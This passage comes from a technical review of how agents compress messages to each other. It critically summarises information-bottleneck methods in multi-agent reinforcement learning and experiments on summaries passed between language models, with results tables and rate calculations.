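bits per step, which Nixon calls the critical rate. In a simulated world with five states, a sender with 16 memory states had 781 classes and a receiver with one had 289, so the critical rate was 1.43 bits. The long-run limit falls when some classes are more common than others. It was 0.29 bits if the agents acted at random and 0.08 if they acted nearly optimally.

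| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Some distortion must remain if a receiver class that actually comes up contains more sender classes than there are messages | Proved |
| Above the long-run limit, distortion falls exponentially with the length of the run | Proved if steps are independent and the receiver's actions don't affect what the sender sees |
| The same long-run limit applies when steps depend on each other | Proved as a lower bound; only argued to be achievable |
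| Distortion drops near the critical rate | Simulated in small worlds |
| A formula for agents that affect each other's observations | Conjectured |

The conjectured two-way formula uses directed information, a form of mutual information that counts influence only forward in time. The case where two agents see complementary parts of the world is also open.

The simulations support the general idea better than the specific rate. In the five-state world, distortion dropped sharply near 1.4 bits. But one of the receiver's classes contained 43 of the sender's classes, and separating those within one step takes 5.4 bits. Nixon's theorem implies that some distortion must remain at any lower rate.

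A stricter test, which allowed less distortion in longer runs, gave minimum rates of 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits for runs of two to five steps. The critical rates were 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29. With five possible observations per step, there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 possible histories of up to those lengths, and identifying one takes 5, 8, 10 and 12 whole bits. The simulated code therefore needed as many bits as identifying the whole history, and apparently gained nothing from what the receiver knew.

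The agents the theory describes would also have trouble reaching the long-run limit. The proposed code requires the receiver to store and decode whole blocks of steps, but the theory defines the receiver by its limited memory.

The information bottleneck's penalty on I(X;M) counts all the information in the message, including what the receiver already knows. Nixon proves that, for error-free communication, the resulting rate exceeds the long-run limit by the entropy of the receiver's own classes. In the five-state world, a sender that ignored the receiver's knowledge would need 2.39 bits per step for nearly optimal behaviour, instead of 0.08.

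### Where the theory enters the design

Ozyilkan and colleagues used the theory most directly in training. Their loss is an upper bound on the theoretical rate plus a penalty for distortion, and whether the network learned to bin depended on which bound they used.

In RDcomm, the theory mainly guided the choice of components. The theory's conditions suggest dropping irrelevant and redundant cells, but none of the losses in the three training stages includes the number of bits sent. Two adjustable thresholds, one for confidence and one for matching, determine how much is sent. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum rate only to judge the finished system. Kharitonov and colleagues used their minimum the same way.

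Nixon's theory has not yet guided a learned system. Its simulated codes come from a clustering algorithm that uses classes computed in advance. Nixon suggests applications to human feedback on AI models and to communication between language models of different sizes, but calls these qualitative because there is not yet a practical way to count the classes such a model distinguishes.

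## Does an information bottleneck save bandwidth in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared world, usually for a common reward. Many learn to send each other messages, most often vectors of real numbers. Researchers have added information-bottleneck terms to the training loss to make these messages fit a limited channel. Such a term reduces the information in a message but doesn't by itself reduce the number of bits sent. The measured savings come mostly from sending fewer numbers, rounding them, or sending no message.

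### From limited bandwidth to low entropy

Wang, He and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, built the best-known system of this kind, IMAC. At every step, each agent sends a vector of d real numbers to a central scheduler, which sends a combined message back to each agent. Wang and colleagues argue in three steps that limited bandwidth caps the entropy of these vectors:

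1. The sender must round each number X to a multiple of some step Δ. The rounded number has an entropy of about h(X) − log₂ Δ bits, where h(X) is the differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables.
2. By Shannon's source coding theorem, no code can average fewer bits than this entropy.
3. A noiseless channel with a bandwidth of B hertz and K signal levels carries at most 2B log₂ K bits per second.

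For an agent that sends n messages per second, it follows that

h(M) ≤ (2B log₂ K)/n + d log₂ Δ.

For example, a 1,000-hertz channel with two signal levels carries 2,000 bits per second, so an agent that sends ten messages a second can use 200 bits for each.

The inequality is correct, but it describes the best possible code. A high-entropy message cannot fit through the channel, and a low-entropy message fits only if an engineer rounds the numbers and builds an entropy coder for them.

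The entropy of learned messages is hard to measure, so Wang and colleagues use variance instead. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so messages with small variance cannot have high entropy.

### The penalty and the scheduler

Each agent in IMAC learns to maximise

expected return − β × average of D(p(m|h)‖z(m)),

where h is what the agent observes plus the last message from the scheduler, and z is a fixed Gaussian prior. The second term is the variational bound on the mutual information between h and the message. The return takes the place of the bottleneck's I(M;Y), so the agent trades complexity against utility instead of informativeness.

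Wang and colleagues treat the scheduler as one more agent and penalise the information that its output carries about the incoming messages. The scheduler gives each message a weight for each receiver. These weights determine how much agents influence one another, but every agent still sends its full vector to the scheduler at every step.

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *INFOBOT*, had already tried a similar penalty on the receiving side. Most of their experiments use single agents, which lose reward for relying on information about their goal and so follow general habits unless the goal matters. In a short multi-agent experiment, agents moved among landmarks and exchanged symbols, and each agent was penalized when information from another changed its choice of action. Average test reward was −0.920 without communication, −0.472 with unpenalized communication and −0.380 with the penalty.

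The penalty therefore added 0.09 to the 0.45 that communication had gained. Goyal and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and they do not count bits. A penalty on using a message also does not stop the sender from transmitting as much as before.

### What IMAC achieved

Wang and colleagues simulated narrow bandwidth in their tests. A network layer recorded the variance of the messages during training and reduced it during execution. No agent rounded or encoded its messages, so the tests measure how well agents cope with lower-variance messages, not how many bits they save.

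In a navigation task where teams had to cover a set of landmarks without colliding, IMAC learned faster than three earlier methods for limited bandwidth, including with teams of five and ten. A prior with a variance of 1 worked best, and smaller and larger variances slowed learning. In two StarCraft II battles, agents with the IMAC penalty started level with or behind agents with unlimited communication, but later overtook them.

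The most detailed numbers come from a task with four predators and two prey, in which Wang and colleagues had predators trained with each method chase prey trained with each method. IMAC's predators scored highest against four of the five kinds of prey and third against prey trained with SchedNet, a method that selects which agents may speak.

The results with squeezed messages are mixed. Wang and colleagues compared IMAC with a version of MADDPG, a standard training algorithm, that adds communication. Against squeezed MADDPG prey, squeezed IMAC predators scored 26 to 46 and squeezed MADDPG predators scored 16 to 26. Against ordinary IMAC prey, the IMAC predators scored 10 to 12 and the MADDPG predators scored 22 to 29. They conclude that IMAC copes better with limited bandwidth, but their table supports this only for some opponents.

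### How a 32-bit message can take 1,024 bits

Suppose a message consists of 32 numbers, each of which follows a standard Gaussian overall. In each number, the sender's input contributes a variance of 0.75, and noise that the sender adds contributes 0.25. Each number then carries ½ log₂(1/0.25) = 1 bit about the input, so the whole message carries 32 bits.

| How the sender transmits the message | Bits |
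|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | 1,024 |
| 16-bit floating-point numbers | 512 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.5, with 4 bits per number | 128 |
| Rounded to steps of 0.5 and entropy-coded | about 98 |
| Mutual information | 32 |

Entropy coding cannot go below 98 bits because it also encodes the sender's noise. Li's method with shared random numbers would need only about 38 bits, but the sender would have to search billions of candidates for each message.

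Suppose the designer raises β until the noise has a variance of 0.5 and the message carries only 16 bits of information. The rounded message still takes about 98 bits, because the penalty pulls the overall distribution of each number towards the standard Gaussian. It takes the same number of bits if the penalty reaches zero and the message is pure noise.

The bottleneck makes rounding safer. In the example, rounding to steps of 0.5 reduces the information per number only from 1 bit to about 0.96, because the receiver already tolerates noise larger than the rounding error. A network trained without noise might encode something important in the sixth decimal place, which rounding would erase. Widening the steps as the noise grows saves bits, but the designer has to do it because the training loss doesn't.

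The variance of the prior has a similar limitation. Dividing the sender's numbers, its noise and the prior's standard deviation by ten leaves the KL divergence unchanged. A narrower prior therefore saves bits only if the rounding step stays fixed. Reducing the variance from 10 to 1 then saves ½ log₂ 10 ≈ 1.7 bits per number.

### Sending fewer numbers

A simpler way to save bandwidth is to shorten the message vector. In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) set the size of each message to a fraction of the observation's size. When they cut this fraction from 30% to 5% without a bottleneck term, agents won fewer StarCraft battles. Their win rate fell further when each agent communicated with only a few others, since each message then mattered more.

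With the bottleneck term, agents did about as well or better with 67 to 83% fewer numbers per message. The designer shortens the message vector, and the term helps the agents decide what to put in it. The term helped most at the 5% message size and made little difference when messages were large. The sampled, noisy message had to feed directly into the network that chose the actions. Applying the penalty to a side branch worked much worse.

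Duan and colleagues describe the spread of the prior as a control on capacity, and it works as one here because they keep the noise above 0.01. With that minimum, a number can carry up to about 6.6 bits if the prior's spread is 1, and about 3.3 bits if it is 0.1. They did not convert either figure into transmitted bits.

Bandwidth can also vary over time, as when robots move in and out of range. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (Vindbjerg, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a channel that delivers only the first part of each 32-number message, about ten numbers on average. IMAC's encoder produces all the numbers at once, so nothing makes it put the important ones first. Vindbjerg and colleagues instead generate the numbers one at a time, each depending on those before it, and penalise the agents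 when cutting a message short lowers the team's predicted return. This penalty moves useful information to the start of the message, as an impatient receiver does.

In a task where robots inspected objects together, the new system's average return was competitive with the others'. Its advantage was that it was more reliable than an ordinary bottleneck at the lowest bandwidths. The comparison used three random seeds.

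### Silence as a message of length zero

An agent that sends a fixed-length message at every step uses the same bandwidth whether or not it has anything to report. Gating lets it send nothing, which turns the fixed-length code into a variable-length one. For example, an agent that sends a 4-bit message at one step in ten averages 0.4 bits per step.

Silence can also inform the receiver. If a search robot always reports a target when it finds one, its silence means it has not found one. If an agent sends a message in one step out of ten, the choice between speaking and silence can carry up to h(0.1) = 0.47 bits per step. This takes no extra bandwidth only if the receiver can tell that a step has passed without a message. If the sender must send a one-bit flag at every step, the average rises to 1.4 bits, much as an end marker lengthens every message.

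Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards True Lossless Sparse Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for the smallest share of messages that agents can send without losing any reward, which they call the lossless budget. They first trained agents with unlimited communication and the extra task of using the messages to reconstruct what every agent saw. They then found and blocked null messages, whose presence or absence changed the reward by less than about 0.001. The agents needed no further training.

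In the traffic task, cars had to cross a junction without seeing each other. In the other task, predators with a short field of view searched for a prey. The earlier method in the table, I2C, estimates how much each message would affect its receiver.

| Task | Type of message | Lossless budget | Budget with I2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, easy | Continuous | 61% | not given |
| Traffic, hard | Continuous | 46% | 63% |
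| Traffic, easy | Discrete | 82% | not given |
| Traffic, medium | Discrete | 52% | 66% |
| Predators and prey | Continuous | 24% | 48% |
| Predators and prey | Discrete | 26% | 48% |

The predators could drop three quarters of their messages, probably because most predators have nothing to report until one sees the prey. The blind cars needed to communicate far more. Below the lossless budget, success fell gradually towards the level without communication.

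Agents can therefore stay silent without loss when their messages would not have changed what the receivers do. Messages with narrow meanings are also easier to block, because a message that covers many situations may matter in one of them. In the hard traffic task, agents trained for reward alone used the same message for about 27 different observations on average, and 54% of the messages they sent were null. With the reconstruction task, they used the same message for about 17 observations on average, and 3% of messages were null.

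These figures seem inconsistent, since agents shouldn't be able to drop more than half of all messages if only 3% are null. Karten and colleagues note that blocking some messages reveals others that agents can also drop, which may explain the difference.

The order of training also matters. Agents that learned to talk, act and respect a 70% budget all at once took about twice as long as agents that first learned to talk freely and then adapted to the budget. This resembles what happened with length penalties in signalling games. In the maze experiment by Kalinowska and colleagues, though, a late penalty barely reduced the number of hints. Blocking null messages that are on a list does not require the sender to discover that it can do without them.

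The lossless budget is measured in messages rather than bits. Continuous messages usually had lower budgets than discrete ones, but one continuous message can take hundreds of bits, while a discrete message from a vocabulary of 16 takes four bits.

### A bottleneck, a codebook and a gate

In *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), the sender compresses its observation into 64 numbers under a bottleneck penalty, then replaces them with the nearest of 16 learned vectors, as in VQ-VIB. The receiver has the same 16 vectors, so each message only has to identify one of them, which takes 4 bits. A gate controls whether the sender transmits anything at each step.

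Four agents searched a 20 by 20 grid for targets, each seeing only the 5 by 5 cells around it. Farooq and Iqbal ran every method with eight random seeds.

| Method | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 13.75% | 0 |
| Random gate with the codebook | 22.1% | 1,400 |
| Fixed schedule | 26.5% | 850 |
| Bottleneck with continuous messages | 28.8% | 2,616 |
| Full communication | 35.2% | 2,800 |
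| Full method without any cost for speaking | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Full method | 38.75% | 800 |

Farooq and Iqbal describe this as a 181.8% improvement in performance with a 71.4% reduction in bandwidth, but the improvement is relative to no communication and the reduction is relative to full communication. Compared with full communication, the success rate rose by only 3.6 percentage points. When they gave full communication an equally large network, its success rate reached 36.1%. The remaining difference had a p-value of 0.048, above their significance threshold of 0.01.

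The reported standard deviations and effect size also seem inconsistent. Standard deviations of about 2 points would put the full method more than 11 standard deviations above no communication, but the paper gives an effect size of 2.55. The advantage over no communication is large either way.

The table suggests that the penalty for speaking produced the saving in bandwidth. Without it, agents that still had the bottleneck, the codebook and the gate used as many bits as agents with full communication. Adding the penalty cut messages from about 720 to about 200 per episode. The timing of messages also mattered, because a fixed schedule with about the same bandwidth had a success rate 12 percentage points lower. A stricter gate cut traffic further but reduced success to 32.1% at 450 bits and 18.9% at 200 bits.

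The bottleneck on its own saved only 7% of the bits. The count of 2,616 bits is also hard to interpret, since it is enough for only about 82 32-bit numbers. The agents must have either communicated very rarely or sent their numbers at much lower precision.

The agents used some of the 16 vectors more than others, so their 4-bit messages had an average entropy of 3.1 bits. An entropy coder could therefore save up to about 22% more bandwidth. The experiment covers one simulated task, which Farooq and Iqbal name as a limitation.

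### Bottlenecks spread across several agents

When several agents hold different parts of the picture, each needs its own bottleneck. Xiao, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Emergent Communications for Agentic AI Networking*, give each agent k the loss

task loss − λₜ I(Yₖ;C) + λ_c I(Sₖ;C),

where Sₖ is what the agent observes, Yₖ is its target and C stands for the messages. The λ's set the two weights. Agents train on this loss with variational bounds in place of the information terms, and act separately afterwards.

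The main theorem bounds the generalisation error, the gap between the average loss on the training data and on new data. In one special case, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2σ √(D/(δn)),

where n is the number of training examples and σ measures how much the loss varies. The factor D grows exponentially with the divergence between the learned network weights and a prior over weights. Four times as many examples therefore halve the bound.

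Xiao and colleagues argue, without proof, that penalising I(Sₖ;C) keeps D small. D depends on how far training moved the weights, while I(Sₖ;C) depends on how much the messages reveal about the observations. The theorem would also hold for agents trained without a bottleneck.

In one experiment, one agent watched smartphone traffic and another allocated resources on a working 5G test network. The agents were more accurate than a system that trained communication separately with an autoencoder, and the gap between their performance on training data and new data was smaller. The experiment did not measure how many bits the agents exchanged.

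A related framework, *SANEmerg* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), treats information and bandwidth as separate constraints. It limits the number of values in each message to respect the bandwidth, and limits the mutual information to represent the agents' limited computing power. A learned filter scores each value by its contribution to the task, so agents can drop the least important ones without retraining when the channel narrows. On a similar 5G test network, the agents reached about 96% accuracy at 250 bits per second, while the autoencoder system needed nearly 750 bits per second to reach its maximum of about 76%.

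### Which studies counted bits

*On the Role of Emergent Communication for Social Learning* (Karten, Kailas and colleagues, 2023) most directly tests whether information terms shorten messages. The table shows what each study measured.

| Study | Measure of communication | Counts transmitted bits? |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | None, only reward | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Variance of the messages | No |
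| Duan and colleagues | Numbers per message | No |
| Vindbjerg and colleagues | Numbers received per message | No |
| Karten and colleagues, 2022 | Share of possible messages sent | No |
| Karten and colleagues, 2023 | Bits per message | Yes, at 32 bits per number |
| Farooq and Iqbal | Bits per episode | Yes |
| Xiao and colleagues, generalisation bounds | None, only accuracy | No |
| Xiao and colleagues, *SANEmerg* | Bits per second | Yes |

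In the 2023 experiment, ten cars had to cross the blind traffic junction. The sender wrote its message one piece at a time and could close it with an end marker. One term penalised the information the message carried about the input, and another penalised overlap between the pieces. The sender could leave out pieces that repeated earlier content, so reducing information could also shorten messages.

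| Weight on the information terms | Success | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 64 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 70 |
| 0.001 | 98.6% | 122 |
| 0 | 97.6% | 148 |
| Fixed-length message | 82.2% | 512 |

The largest reduction, from 512 to 148 bits, came from writing the message in pieces and letting its length vary. The information terms then cut the length by more than half, with no loss of success. With a weight of 1, training failed. A 64-bit message contains only two numbers, and the sender used about three significant digits of each. Karten and colleagues estimate that rounding would shrink it to about 20 bits.

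## How much can language models leave out of messages to each other?

Small networks in a signalling game must develop a code before they can shorten it. Language models already share one, ordinary text, so research on them can start with how much of the sender's information a message needs to contain. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the receiver often did as well with a short message as with the full context, and sometimes better. When short messages failed, it was often because the receiver didn't use information it had or the sender chose the wrong thing to say, rather than because information was missing.

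### One model summarises, another answers

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, studied pairs of models. The sender, which they call the compressor, reads a long document and a question and writes a summary. The receiver, which they call the predictor, answers the question using only the summary. Many systems that research a topic on the web use this arrangement, with small, cheap senders and one large receiver.

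The senders were open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters from three families, Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3. The receivers ranged from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 405 billion, and included GPT-4o. The researchers used five datasets:

- LongHealth: 20 synthetic patient records of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 words, with questions about each patient
- FinanceBench: excerpts of 21,500 tokens (words or parts of words) from company filings
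- QASPER: research papers on language processing
- WildChat: records of conversations with a chatbot
- FineWeb: web pages

On the first three, another model judged whether each answer was right. On the last two, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the reference answer.

### Estimating the information in a summary

Estimating mutual information requires p(m|x), the probability of writing summary m for document x, and p(m), the summary's overall probability. A language model can supply the first. The second is as hard to compute for long documents as it was for images, so He and colleagues average over a sample of N documents instead:

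estimate = average of log₂ [ p(m|x) / ((1/N) Σ p(m|x′)) ],

where x′ runs over all N documents, including x itself. They used 20 documents and 20 summaries of each.

If a summary of one patient's record is a thousand times more probable given that record than given any of the other 19, the estimate is 4.29 bits. If it is a trillion times more probable, the estimate is 4.32 bits. That is the maximum, because the ratio inside the logarithm can never exceed N, which is 20 here, and log₂ 20 = 4.32. He and colleagues prove this cap. They also call the estimator unbiased, but the estimate must be too low whenever the true value is above the cap, and a summary of a few sentences can easily carry more than 4.32 bits about a patient.

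The estimate therefore measures how well a summary identifies which of 20 documents it came from. A summary that contained only the patient's name would reach the maximum but wouldn't help answer the questions. The published examples of LongHealth questions name the patient, so the receiver already has the name as side information and doesn't need those bits, but the estimator counts them in full.

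The largest Qwen and Gemma senders reached the cap on LongHealth, and models with only 3 billion parameters reached it on FinanceBench. He and colleagues saw senders reach the cap mostly where the documents differed greatly and so were easy to tell apart. The estimate can't rank two senders that are both at the cap.

Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense, so the researchers mostly computed the probabilities with a second model of 7 or 8 billion parameters from a different family. Changing this second model shifted all the estimates by a roughly constant amount and left the ranking of senders by size unchanged. The estimates can therefore be used to compare senders on the same documents, but not as absolute numbers of bits.

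### What the rate-distortion curves measure

He and colleagues define the rate as the estimated mutual information divided by the number of tokens in the summary, and distortion as one minus the receiver's accuracy. Unlike the rate in rate-distortion theory, this one rises when a sender conveys the same information in fewer tokens. The curve therefore compares more and less concise models, and doesn't show how accuracy falls as one model's message gets shorter.

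To each receiver's results they fitted

D(R) = C e^(−bR) + D₀,

a form borrowed from the rate-distortion function of a Gaussian source. D₀ is the error that remains however dense the summary, for example because the receiver reasons badly or the judge makes mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that text is not Gaussian and use the formula only to compare receivers. The Llama curves cover three sizes of sender, and the formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass through almost any three points that fall and level off. A good fit is not evidence for the exponential.

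Much of the difference in rate comes from length. The Qwen sender with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as the one with 1.5 billion, but its summaries were 4.6 times shorter, so each summary carried only about a fifth more information. Accuracy rose by 60%, so the information estimate missed most of what made the larger model's summaries better.

The strongest reported correlation is between mutual information and perplexity on FineWeb (r = −0.84), for Llama senders and questions whose answers appear in the page. It shows that the mutual information estimate, which takes little compute, is a useful signal when documents are similar in kind and senders differ a lot in ability.

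He and colleagues also prompted senders to write three, six or nine sentences, which is closer to a test of how much a model can leave out. On LongHealth and FinanceBench, accuracy and mutual information barely changed with length. Three sentences were enough for these questions, provided the sender could pick out the right information.

### A larger sender or a larger receiver?

Accuracy depended much more on the sender than on the receiver. On LongHealth, answers were up to 3.1 times as accurate with senders of 7 to 8 billion parameters as with senders of 1 to 1.5 billion. With the larger senders, accuracy was also four percentage points higher than when GPT-4o read the whole record. Raising the receiver from 70 to 405 billion parameters improved accuracy by at most 12% on LongHealth and 1% on FinanceBench. In a regression on both datasets, the sender's model family mattered most, followed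 by the sender's size and then the receiver's size. Receivers did no better with senders of their own family.

The comparison favours senders somewhat because its range of senders starts with very small models. Receivers also improved when they grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion, and their performance levelled off only after that.

He and colleagues found that the larger Qwen sender needed only 1.3% more computation per summary, because it has about 4.7 times as many parameters but writes 4.6 times fewer tokens. This calculation multiplies the computation per token by the number of tokens written, and seems to leave out the computation needed to read the record, which is far longer than the summary. Larger Llama senders, however, wrote longer summaries of chat histories.

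A better sender helps because making a summary longer would not correct a false statement. Among faulty summaries, 36% stated a wrong answer, 33% contained nothing relevant and 30% left out necessary details. In one summary with a wrong answer, the sender gave 1995 as the year of a patient's first heart diagnosis, when the record mentioned a heart attack in 1989.

On 20 web research tasks, locally run Qwen senders with 3 billion parameters kept 99% of a leading model's quality at 26% of the API cost.

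### A complete message that the receiver cannot read

A summary can also fail a receiver with a limited way of reading, even if an ideal reader could decide as well from the summary as from the full context. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, where they call such a message Bayes-sufficient.

In their construction, a gauge shows a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and an alarm must sound if the number is 4 or more. The sender sees the gauge reading and a 27-bit serial number unrelated to the alarm. The receiver can only compare the number it gets with a fixed cut-off and sound the alarm if the number is at least that high. If it gets the gauge reading itself, it makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 4.

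Now the sender drops the serial number and renumbers the readings:

| Gauge reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm should sound | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Number sent | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The message carries 3 bits instead of 30, and anyone who knows the renumbering can recover the reading. But when the numbers sent are put in order, the right answers alternate between no and yes, so wherever the receiver puts its cut-off, it is wrong for at least three of the eight readings. With 2m readings it makes at least m − 1 mistakes, so with 1,000 readings it is wrong at least 49.9% of the time. According to the theorem, for any degree of compression there is a task like this with no errors on the full context and an error rate arbitrarily close to one half on the sufficient message.

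A better sender would send 1 for "sound" and 0 for "silent". But the shortest code can also fail. If the sender swaps the two digits, the message still carries one bit, all of it relevant, and lies exactly on the information-bottleneck limit. But the receiver can do no better than always sounding the alarm or never sounding it, and is wrong half the time.

Agents that train together avoid this problem because the receiver learns whatever code the sender uses. A language model deployed with a fixed prompt does not learn the sender's code. The resulting loss is the same kind as the last term in Le and colleagues' equation for kinship terms, which measures the divergence between the best receiver and the actual one.

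Xie and colleagues turn this into an equation for the advantage of a short message over the full context:

advantage = burden saved − information omitted − mismatch.

The burden, or protocol tax, is how much further a text pushes the actual receiver from the best that a receiver of its kind could do, for instance by distracting it. The mismatch is how much harder the short form is to read than the original. The equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures its terms, which the experiments could not fully separate.

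### The same failure in language models

Xie and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter receiver (Qwen3.5-9B) choose the next step in a task with only partial information about the situation. A larger sender (an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on most tasks) had more information and could send the receiver at most 128 tokens. A step counted as correct if the receiver chose both the right target, such as a file or tool, and the right kind of action.

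| Task | No message | Full context | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench (finding relevant code) | 63% | 29% | 78% |
| RepoBench (completing code) | 64% | 82% | 83% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 0% | 5% | 52% |
| τ-bench (customer service) | 14% | 17% | 14% |
| ToolSandbox (using software tools) | 89% | 90% | 65% |
| BFCL (calling functions) | 98% | 100% | 75% |

On ContextBench, the receiver did worse with the full context than with no message, so the sender helped mainly by selecting what to pass on. On ToolSandbox and BFCL, the receiver already knew enough, and the messages misled it. In one case, a user asked for the temperature. Without a message, the receiver chose the weather tool, but when the sender told it to read the earlier messages instead, it did. With GPT-5.4 as the sender and OpenAI models as receivers, short messages raised ToolSandbox accuracy to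 99% or 100%, so the earlier harm came from the pairing of models, not from the messages being short.

To test readability alone, the researchers kept the recommendation the same but replaced plain field names and action words with indirect labels. Accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, 6 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and did not change on BFCL. The theorem allows much larger losses, but language models read flexibly. Ordinary formatting had a larger effect in another comparison. Accuracy on ToolSandbox was 75% with messages in a structured format and 56% with messages in prose.

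They also gave identical ContextBench messages to eight receivers, whose accuracy ranged from 4% to 73%. Most receivers chose the right action when they found the right file, but GLM-5 did so only 55% of the time and MiniMax-M2.5 only 5%. Both often chose to read the file when the answer key required editing it.

These results qualify He and colleagues' advice to favor a stronger sender. Replacing a sender of the receiver's own size with a stronger one helped on ContextBench and RepoBench but hurt on ToolSandbox and BFCL. Across 41 combinations of receiver and task, the stronger sender tended to help when the receiver alone scored below about 63%. The receivers in He and colleagues' experiments saw only a summary of the document, which puts them at the low-scoring end, where a stronger sender helps most. On τ-bench, however, the stronger sender didn't help even though the receiver alone scored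 14%.

### How success falls as messages get shorter

A lower limit on errors follows from Fano's inequality, which Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply to every kind of memory that a language model compresses. If the answer has entropy H given the question, the message carries at most B bits and there are A possible answers, then

error rate ≥ (H − B − 1)/log₂ A.

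With a million equally likely answers, a 9-bit message leaves an error rate of at least 50%. For yes-or-no questions, this lower bound is never above zero, so it rules out no error rate. The bound rarely restricts language models, because a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits. Real messages fail even when they are much longer than the bound requires.

In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how much teams of models lose by having to communicate. For each problem, they looked for a set of facts that together settle the decision but leave it open if any one is removed. Across eight models and 12 collections of documents, success was 22.9 points lower when the facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. That gap also reflects other differences, such as who makes the final decision. When the team had to find the same facts in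 source documents, success fell by another 19.9 points.

Xie and colleagues varied message length by showing receivers only the first part of each message. The table gives the average accuracy of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes.

| Tokens shown | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 57% | 63% | 70% | 70% | 68% | 70% |
| ToolSandbox | 88% | 67% | 58% | 40% | 27% | 25% |

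On ContextBench, the first 16 tokens of a message worked as well as the first 128. Each message gave the action and its target before the explanation, so cutting the end lost little useful information. On ToolSandbox, performance fell as the excerpts got longer. The researchers deliberately favoured cases where the sender had failed before, and longer excerpts from a wrong message mislead more. The test covers only 20 steps per task, so the percentages are rough.

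Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, used artificial tasks in which they could calculate the exact value of each message. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If each reports only its own probability that they match, both say 50%, whatever they saw. Both reports are honest, but together they give no information about whether the connectors match. Chu and Shen define the loss as how much more uncertainty remains given the reports than given all the evidence, which here is 1 bit. In a related task with nine levels of loss, the measured penalty for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the calculated loss to within 0.03 bits. In a harder version of the connector task, sending facts instead of probabilities raised accuracy from 44 of 60 to 60 of 60.

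In another task, one agent held a table of yes-or-no entries and the other knew which entry mattered. With a limit of 64 tokens, agents that asked first were right in all 100 cases. When the table holder had to send entries without knowing the question, the receiver was right in 74. For a table of 1,024 entries, asking takes 10 bits and answering takes 1, while a sender that cannot be asked must send roughly 1,000 bits. The 10 bits needed to ask are the question's entropy. Colaco and Lahjouji mistakenly give that figure as the extra communication needed when the sender doesn't know the question, which is about a hundred times larger here.

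A compact format removed the advantage of asking for small tables. When the sender wrote tables of up to 64 entries as hexadecimal digits, the whole table fitted into the 64 tokens and the receiver was right every time.

### What should count as distortion?

For cars that share sensor data, Liu and colleagues measured distortion using the best possible predictor, which suits a receiver that will be trained on the messages. For a fixed language model, the relevant distortion is the error of that model with its prompt and format, as in He and colleagues' definition. Two familiar rules of information theory do not hold under this definition. More information can increase the error, as the full context did on ContextBench, and rewriting a message without losing information can also change the error. As a result, mutual information does not determine the lowest distortion a message can reach,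 and a curve measured with one receiver may not apply to another.

The error also depends on how many tokens the receiver can use for reasoning. Chu and Shen sent the full table of 1,024 entries in a message of at most 256 tokens. The receiver found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases with a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens, and in all 25 with a limit of 32,768. A shorter message can therefore require the receiver to use more tokens to decode it.

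Scoring a single step can also distort the result. GLM-5 received a message naming a file to edit but chose to read the file first, explaining that it needed to examine the existing code. Xie and colleagues count this as an error, though many programmers would do the same. The 0% on SWE-bench Lite has a similar cause. Without a message, the receiver named the right file about 90% of the time but chose to read it or run a test. Some of the gain from messages there comes from the sender conveying which action is scored as correct. Judging whole tasks would avoid this, but would make it harder to tell which message caused a failure.

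Tests on whole tasks also show that compression can slow agents down even when it saves tokens. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran agents nearly 35,000 times on programming and command-line tasks while the agents compressed their own histories, in effect sending messages to themselves. On the command-line tasks, some agents used about a third as many tokens as an agent without compression but took 20 to 80% longer. The same compression rule also performed quite differently across models.

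## Do language models invent shorter codes of their own?

Language models already share ordinary language, so an invented code is useful only if it improves on a plain description that any other model can read. People who run the models have a reason to want a shorter code, because providers bill by the token. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the token to a currency and reports that models on the marketplace OpenRouter processed 27 trillion tokens a week in March 2026, about 68 times as many as 15 months earlier.

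Language models devise shorter codes when a prompt, a selection procedure or a training loss pushes them to, but otherwise they mostly describe things in full. The published reductions in length also tend not to count the dictionary that the receiver has to read.

### Without a price, descriptions stay long

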